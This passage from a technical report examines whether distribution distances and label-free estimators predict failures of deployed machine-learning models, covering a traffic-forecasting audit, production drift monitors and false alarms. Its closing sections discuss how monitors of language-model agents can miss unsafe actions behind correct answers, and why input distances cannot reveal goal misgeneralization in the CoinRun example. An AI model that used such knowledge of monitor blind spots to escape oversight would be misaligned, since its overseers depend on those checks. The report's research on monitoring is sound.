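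MOVAL was compared with temperature scaling, thresholded confidence and similar confidence-based methods, but not with transport methods. The paper mentions COT only as something to add later. The study is therefore not evidence for or against COT, and the two papers don't provide enough information to rank MOVAL against TPOT. Thresholded confidence appears in both papers, with a gap of 27 points or more on radar and about 4 on MOVAL's classification tasks. The papers average differently, but the contrast suggests that an estimator's track record in one field may not hold in another.

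MOVAL also depends less on the class mix, but is still affected by it. When the deployment data contained only the two rarest of ten classes, calibrating by class reduced the gap from 27.0 to 21.7 points. COT would be unreliable there too. If it took its class proportions from the balanced held-out data, those two classes would hold a fifth of the labels, and COT would estimate an error of 80% even for a perfect, fully confident classifier.

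Li and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample when the shift is severe, and a manual review when the estimated class proportions differ greatly from those in the held-out data. This advice also applies to COT, because unusual predicted proportions could result from either a drifting model or a new mix of cases.

### What the estimate leaves out

COT estimates how often a model fails but does not identify which input features are responsible, because the inputs affect its estimate only through the model's outputs. If dirt on a lens and fog lead to the same output probabilities, they lead to the same estimate.

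The coupling gives a partial diagnosis by class. In the four-input example, it gives label 2 to an input that the model assigned to class 1, which suggests that the model now predicts class 1 too often. It can't show which of the three identical outputs is the mistake, and it doesn't link the error to any input feature, such as a pixel, sensor or column.

If COT's estimated error rate jumps from 5% to 20%, the operator has a reason to investigate or to pay for a few hundred labels, but doesn't yet know whether to check the camera or the database. To find the feature responsible, the operator has to go back to the inputs, for example with XPE, which requires stored training examples and a plausible match for each new example.

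## Whether a larger distance means a worse model in traffic forecasting and production

Many monitoring systems measure how far the new inputs are from the old ones and treat a large distance as a warning, without estimating the model's error. The invented shifts in the section on bounds show that this can fail in principle. Traffic forecasting is a good practical test because the true traffic is known within one to three hours of a forecast, and researchers can then compare the distance with the actual error.

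### An audit of nine traffic shifts

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) made this comparison in *Severe but Harmless* for two forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. Both models were trained on large collections of time series so that they can forecast a new series from its recent history without further training. Bishi and colleagues used the released versions unchanged. The data came from 1,248 road sensors in three public datasets. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY record speed every 5 minutes, and LargeST-SD records the number of passing vehicles every 15 minutes. For each sensor, the models received the last 512 readings and forecast the next 12.

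The researchers created three shifts in each dataset: from weekdays to weekends, from rush hour to off-peak, and from most of the sensors to a group in another area. For the first two, they calculated $W_1$ between each sensor's readings before and after the shift and averaged it over the sensors. For the third, they compared each sensor in the new area with the pooled readings of the others. The table shows $W_1$ and the change in each model's average absolute error.

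| Dataset and shift | $W_1$ | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA, weekends | 4.3 mph | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA, off-peak | 6.8 mph | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA, new area | 5.5 mph | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY, weekends | 4.2 mph | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY, off-peak | 7.4 mph | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY, new area | 3.5 mph | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD, weekends | 55.1 vehicles | +28.6% | +8.4% |
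| LargeST-SD, off-peak | 142.2 vehicles | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD, new area | 92.6 vehicles | −26.1% | −25.7% |

The error held steady or fell in seven of the nine settings. On weekends in LargeST-SD it rose by up to 29%, although the weekend shift had the lowest $W_1$ in that dataset. The off-peak shift had the largest distance in every dataset, yet both models became more accurate under it. An operator who investigated only the largest shift in each dataset would have had three false alarms and missed both settings where the error rose.

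To combine datasets with different units, Bishi and colleagues divided each distance by the largest in its dataset. Across the 18 combinations of model and setting, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.51. Both models face the same nine shifts, so the 18 results are not independent. Averaging the two models' results for each shift gave a correlation of −0.47 with a p-value of 0.20, which is too weak to establish a negative relationship. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.87 to 0.30, which is evidence against a strong positive relationship. Across the 18 combinations, the correlation was also negative for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (−0.24), which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and for the difference in averages (−0.44).

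Off-peak traffic is easier for any method to forecast, so a lower error can hide a loss of skill. Bishi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, measuring each model's skill against a simple forecast from historical averages. The correlation between distance and lost skill was then 0.02, with a p-value of 0.98. With only nine settings, the interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.69, so a useful link remains possible. The LargeST-SD weekends still had the largest loss of skill, but the new area in METR-LA no longer counted as a failure.

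One of the seven harmless results depends on the number of sensor groups. With a different number, the error for the new area in LargeST-SD rises instead of falling, which leaves six harmless results out of nine.

### Why a constant offset leaves the error unchanged

Chronos-2 standardizes every input window. It subtracts the window's mean $m(x)$ and divides by its standard deviation $s(x)$ to get the standardized window $z$. It then passes $z$ through a network $g$ and reverses the two steps:

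$$z=\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)},\qquad f(x)=m(x)+s(x)\,g(z).$$

Multiply every reading in the window by a positive number $a$ and add $b$. The mean becomes $a\,m(x)+b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\,s(x)$, so the standardized window does not change and neither does the output of $g$. Reversing the steps gives

$$f(ax+b)=\big(a\,m(x)+b\big)+a\,s(x)\,g(z)=a\,\big(m(x)+s(x)\,g(z)\big)+b=a\,f(x)+b.$$

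Now suppose that a shift adds $b$ to everything, including the value $y$ that the model has to forecast. The new error is $|f(x)+b-(y+b)|=|f(x)-y|$, the same as before. For single readings, $W_1$ is the average gap between matching quantiles,

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\int_0^1\big|F_\mu^{-1}(u)-F_\nu^{-1}(u)\big|\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the value below which a share $u$ of the readings lies. Adding $b$ raises every quantile by $b$, so $W_1=|b|$. The distance can grow without limit while the error stays exactly the same.

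For example, suppose a window contains speeds of 50, 60 and 70, the model forecasts 80 and the true value is 78. If every speed is 30 higher, the model forecasts 110, the true value is 108 and the error is still 2, even though $W_1$ between the original and shifted speeds is 30.

Rescaling can even produce a negative correlation between distance and error. If traffic falls to half its usual level at all times, the model's absolute error also halves, but $W_1$ equals half the average reading. A deeper fall in traffic gives a larger distance and a smaller error. Whether the model has become worse then depends on whether error is measured in vehicles or relative to the level of traffic. In the LargeST-SD off-peak setting, Chronos-2's error fell by 34% when measured in vehicles but rose by 63% relative to the lower level of traffic. When Bishi and colleagues used relative error throughout, the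 correlation was −0.12.

They also checked the algebra on the released models. Doubling a real window doubled the Chronos-2 forecast exactly. Adding 1,000 to every reading changed the error by 0.78%, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM, which standardizes its input slightly differently, passed the same tests almost perfectly.

The proof requires the offset to apply to both the recent history and the value being forecast. If the traffic level changes between them, standardization gives no protection.

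### What went wrong on Saturdays

The LargeST-SD failure occurred mostly on Saturdays. Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. TimesFM's error was 34% higher on Saturdays and 10% lower on Sundays than on weekdays.

The length of the input probably explains this. In LargeST-SD, 512 readings cover a little over five days, so a forecast made at 10 on Saturday morning uses traffic only from early Monday onward. The models do not use the calendar, and five working days in a row suggest that another will follow. By Sunday, the window includes a Saturday. Saturday morning's input looks ordinary, but different traffic follows it. For these models that is a concept shift, which a distance between inputs isn't designed to detect.

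Bishi and colleagues found the cause of the failure without using the distances, by training a traffic network called Graph WaveNet on three datasets of the same size. Its weekend error was 15.6 vehicles after training only on weekends, 15.4 after training on a mixture of days and 29.3 after training only on weekdays, so the problem was the lack of weekends in the training data, not the amount of data. Updating Chronos-2 on unlabelled windows during deployment raised its weekend error from 26.1 to 27.8. The repair that worked for the frozen models was to use Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends, which lowered the weekend error to 21.6.

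Standardization did not help with weekends either. When Graph WaveNet was trained only on weekdays, adding standardization narrowed the gap between weekday and weekend errors from 43% to 26% but raised the weekend error from 24.7 to 27.9 vehicles.

### Distances on standardized inputs, whole windows and embeddings

Bishi and colleagues measured $W_1$ on raw readings in their audit, but the models remove the level of the readings before they forecast. The researchers therefore also computed the distances on standardized windows. The correlation with the change in error was −0.56 for $W_1$ and −0.44 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, so even with the level and scale removed, a larger distance did not go with a larger increase in error.

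Both versions still ignore the order of the readings. The windows (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) contain the same values, so $W_1$ between their readings is 0. If each window is treated as one example with three features, the distance between them is $\sqrt8$, about 2.8. The audit did not test this kind of distance.

Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, compared datasets using whole windows of readings. They rescaled 30 datasets to run from 0 to 1 and drew 20,000 windows of 48 readings from each. They fitted a Gaussian to each set of windows and calculated $W_2$ between the Gaussians with the formula that the OTDD uses as a shortcut. To test whether the distance predicts error, they trained two kinds of forecasting model on one dataset and measured their loss on each of the 30, with and without fine-tuning on the target dataset.

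The correlation between distance and loss was above 0.60 for the two training datasets that the paper presents as representative, one of road traffic and one of electricity use. But for a model trained on hourly Uber rides, a larger distance went with a lower loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that this dataset may be far from Gaussian.

The two studies are compatible because they addressed different questions. Chen and colleagues measured the distance from a model's training data to datasets as different as exchange rates and Wikipedia visits. Bishi and colleagues compared two parts of the same test data, for models whose full training data is not public. Bishi and colleagues expect differences in level and scale to contribute strongly to distances between separate datasets, although Chen and colleagues' rescaling had already removed some of those differences. A distance that separates electricity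 data from exchange rates may be no use for separating Saturdays from Tuesdays on the same road, which is closer to what monitoring requires.

*DISC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, found that no single distance tracks forecasting error well in every task. For example, the Wasserstein distance and two other measures placed Covid deaths, quarterly tourism and a collection of quarterly series close together, while a kernel-based measure placed them far apart. DISC learns how much weight to give each measure from pairs of datasets whose transfer error is already known, then scores a new pair from the distances alone. On test datasets, this raised the average correlation with error by about 10% compared with single measures. The weights have to be learned separately for each model and task, so an operator needs a collection of measured transfer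 errors before the score is useful.

Distances between embeddings have a mixed record too. Bishi and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which the Fréchet distance predicted accuracy unreliably, while estimates based on the model's behaviour did better. The Fréchet distance between two Gaussians is their $W_2$ distance, so this is direct evidence about a Wasserstein distance on embeddings.

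In principle, embeddings should still reduce false alarms, because they do not change when a feature that the network ignores shifts. They would not reveal a change in the correct answers, such as the one on Saturdays.

### How production monitors use the distance

The 2025 review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* lists the measures that 136 sources use to detect changes in data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic appears in 19 sources, the KL divergence in 12 and the Wasserstein distance in nine, counting those that call it the earth mover's distance. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* and found that production systems apply distribution distances mainly to input features and model predictions. Typically, a program compares each feature's recent values with a reference sample and raises an alert if the distance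 is above a threshold.

Computing the distance separately for each feature requires only sorting, has small sampling error even with modest data, and shows which column triggered an alert. But the distance is in the feature's own units, so the monitor has to divide it by something like the standard deviation before the same threshold can work for both age and income.

The main drawback of checking each feature separately is that it can miss changes in how features relate to each other. It can also miss a change in one feature that is too small to cross the threshold but still affects the model. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added artificial noise to COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A detector that checked each feature separately missed a subtle change in age that raised the model's false positive rate. Lists of the model's most important features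 also stayed much the same while its performance fell. They propose an audit whenever any one of four checks raises an alert. This catches more failures, but the false alarms from the four checks also add up.

### Reference windows and false alarms

The reference sample determines what counts as a change. If the reference is last week's data, slow changes go unnoticed. A feature that rises by 1% a week may never trigger an alert, even though it is 68% higher after a year. If the reference is the original training data, the monitor will eventually raise an alert every day, including for changes the team has already examined and accepted.

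Seasonal variation causes a similar problem. Naveed and colleagues list it, along with batch effects and noise, among the things that practitioners find hard to tell apart from real drift. A traffic monitor whose reference contains only weekdays will raise an alert every Saturday. Comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays would stop these alerts, but it would also hide the LargeST-SD failure, because the model is wrong in the same way every week.

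Monitoring more features produces more false alarms. Suppose an operator monitors 100 independent features every day, each with a 1% false-alarm rate. On 63% of days, at least one alert will go off even though nothing has changed. Lowering the rate for each feature to 0.05% keeps the daily chance of any false alarm below 5%, which still means about 18 false alarms a year. The lower rate also requires more computation, because the 99 null comparisons described earlier only allow rates down to 1%, and a rate of 0.05% requires 1,999.

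Large samples create another kind of false alarm, in which the change is real but trivial. With a million readings on each side, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level can flag two distributions whose cumulative shares differ by only 0.2 percentage points. A fixed threshold on the Wasserstein distance avoids this because the distance measures the size of a change, and more data only makes the measurement more precise. The operator still has to decide how large a change should trigger an alert, and the traffic audit suggests that no single threshold will suit every shift.

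The choice of cutoff can matter more than the choice of measure. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) fits a mixture of bell curves to normal data and reports the share of new points that lie outside all of them. With the customary cutoff of three standard deviations, this detector did no better than chance on datasets with 36 and 64 features. A typical normal point in 36 dimensions lies about 6 standard deviations from the centre, so nearly every point counted as unusual. Adjusting the cutoff to the number of features raised the detector's scores to 1.00 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

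Asadi also compared the detector with eight others, including one based on the sliced Wasserstein distance. When only 2% of the points in a window were abnormal, the detector averaged 0.86 over the seven datasets, while none of the other eight averaged more than 0.73. But unlike a distribution distance, it cannot detect a change in the mix of familiar cases, such as when a hospital admits more patients with flu.

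Asadi's results also show that the real false-alarm rate can be far from its target. Thresholds set for a 1% rate on individual points gave rates between 0.96% and 1.14% on five datasets with up to 16 features. The rate was 1.8% with 36 features and 4.1% with 64. An operator can measure the real rate by counting alerts on normal data that was not used to set the threshold.

Engineers learn to ignore alerts when they get too many. In Naveed and colleagues' review, 15 sources report problems with alert quality or thresholds. The same number report a lack of labels, the correct answers used to check a model's predictions. Labels may arrive late, never arrive or be lost because of the response to an alert. For example, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent. Without labels, the operator cannot tell which past alerts were justified and has little basis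 for adjusting the thresholds.

### Tests against simulated production faults

In October 2026, Leest and colleagues tested label-free error estimates against faults like those in production. One experiment, on their music-streaming case, compared two estimates of the model's F1 score. The first re-weights labelled older data to resemble the new data. The second uses the labels of older users matched by optimal transport, as XPE does. The table gives the average error of each estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, next to the error from assuming that performance has not changed.

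| What changed | Assume no change | Re-weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users with low activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join sets activity to zero for half the rows | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport gave the best estimate when only the records were wrong and by far the worst when the users had really changed, as one would expect from a method that assumes labels stay the same.

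Leest and colleagues therefore separate the two causes. Where the pipeline's logs show a fault, such as a failed join or an outdated table, they reproduce it in the labelled older data. They then re-weight these data to match the new users, using only columns that the fault did not affect, and count the model's errors on the result.

The researchers tested the combined method on 12 public prediction tasks and three datasets with a time order, introducing six kinds of fault themselves. For missing data on the 12 tasks, its estimate of the F1 score was off by 2.6 points on average, compared with 4.0 for re-weighting alone, 4.8 for assuming no change and 12.2 for optimal transport. For a loan-default model with missing data, optimal transport estimated accuracy nearly as well as the combined method, with an error of 1.6 points against 1.5.

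The conditions favoured the combined method, because it was given information about which faults had occurred. In a further test with four faults at once, its estimates got worse as fewer of the faults were identified. But even with only one of the four identified, its average error across datasets was lower than that of re-weighting or optimal transport.

Leest and colleagues also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring for the streaming model, with five faults that came and went. The correct answers arrived 37 days late, so the first week's results were not known until week six. That week, a join failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little, and correcting a changed list of payment types would have helped most. In week nine, a mistake in currency units mattered most by far. In week twelve, restoring a badly outdated table of user activity would have lowered the F1 score.

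The simulation flagged a fault whenever a statistical test was significant at the 10% level. Five tests a week for twelve weeks would produce about six false flags if nothing had changed. These do less harm than ordinary false alarms because the next step estimates how much each flagged fault affects the model, and that estimate should be close to zero for a trivial fault.

The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week eight. The drop, which was unrelated to the added faults, came as the real cancellation rate nearly doubled. The reference data and the unlabelled inputs were evidently not enough to anticipate the drop.

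### Evidence from live systems

Companies run monitors of this kind on live systems. Uber built a platform called Michelangelo to serve and monitor its models, and Naveed and colleagues list it among the systems that use distribution distances. But they also note that its published description gives no formal evaluation to support the claim that it works in production. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or in other controlled settings, and nine report an evaluation in live production.

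Most of the evaluations measure how well a monitor detects problems or how fast it runs, and few measure whether it helped the people who received the alerts. Naveed and colleagues describe an earlier review of monitoring for medical AI that found little empirical evidence or practical guidance.

A useful live study would record the distance each week, wait for the labels, and then report how often a large distance preceded a rise in error and how often error rose without a large distance beforehand. The traffic audit did this with stored data. The same study at a bank or hospital would need months of delayed labels, which those organizations often collect anyway.

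### Language models and agents

Of the 94 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review, 50 cover generative AI, which is monitored differently from older models. Monitors of language models and of agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools) mostly use another language model to evaluate the prompts, the answers and the logs of each step. They compare embeddings much less often. Naveed and colleagues list drift in embeddings and in language-model outputs among the open problems, along with the cost of computing embeddings for all production traffic.

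An operator could still apply the methods in this report to prompts by embedding a sample from last month and a sample from this month, then pairing them so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. Reading the pairs that are furthest apart might show that users had begun to ask legal questions or write in another language. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so sampling noise would be a serious problem and the null comparison would be essential.

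A clear shift in prompts does not necessarily mean that the answers have become worse. Users may have moved to easier questions, just as off-peak traffic was easier for the traffic models to forecast. The evidence linking transport distances to results on text comes from fine-tuning, not from predicting when a fixed language model will fail.

Agents add a further difficulty because their inputs include the results of their own earlier actions. If an agent starts to open the wrong files, their contents appear in its later inputs. The distance between this month's logs and last month's therefore reflects changes in both the tasks and the agent. Comparing only the initial requests would avoid this but would leave out the steps where most of the problems can occur. Naveed and colleagues note that an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action, which a check of final answers would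 also miss.

### What a comparison of inputs cannot reveal about a model's aims

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a transport distance predicts goal misgeneralization. Existing research covers errors in forecasting, classification and similar tasks, where the model's goal is clear.

A distance between inputs also seems unlikely to predict whether a model will fail. Two agents trained on the original CoinRun levels could both succeed on every level, although one has learned to reach the coin and the other to run right. When the experimenters move the coin, the first agent still succeeds and the second does not, but the distance between the old and new levels is the same for both. No threshold on that distance can therefore be correct for both agents.

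The size of the shift would also be misleading. Moving a coin changes only a few pixels, so an image-based distance would probably be small. Changing the background of every level would give a much larger distance, but it might not affect an agent trained on varied backgrounds at all.

In this example, a monitor that flags unfamiliar behaviour instead of unfamiliar inputs would pick out the agent with the right goal. The agent that runs right ignores the coin, so it behaves just as it did in training. The agent that pursues the coin now leaves its usual path to reach it, so its behaviour differs more from the training record.

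An engineer who knows that coin positions will vary could instead build test levels in which only the coin moves, then run both agents on them. To tell the agents apart, the engineer would have to record whether each one collected the coin, and that record is a label.
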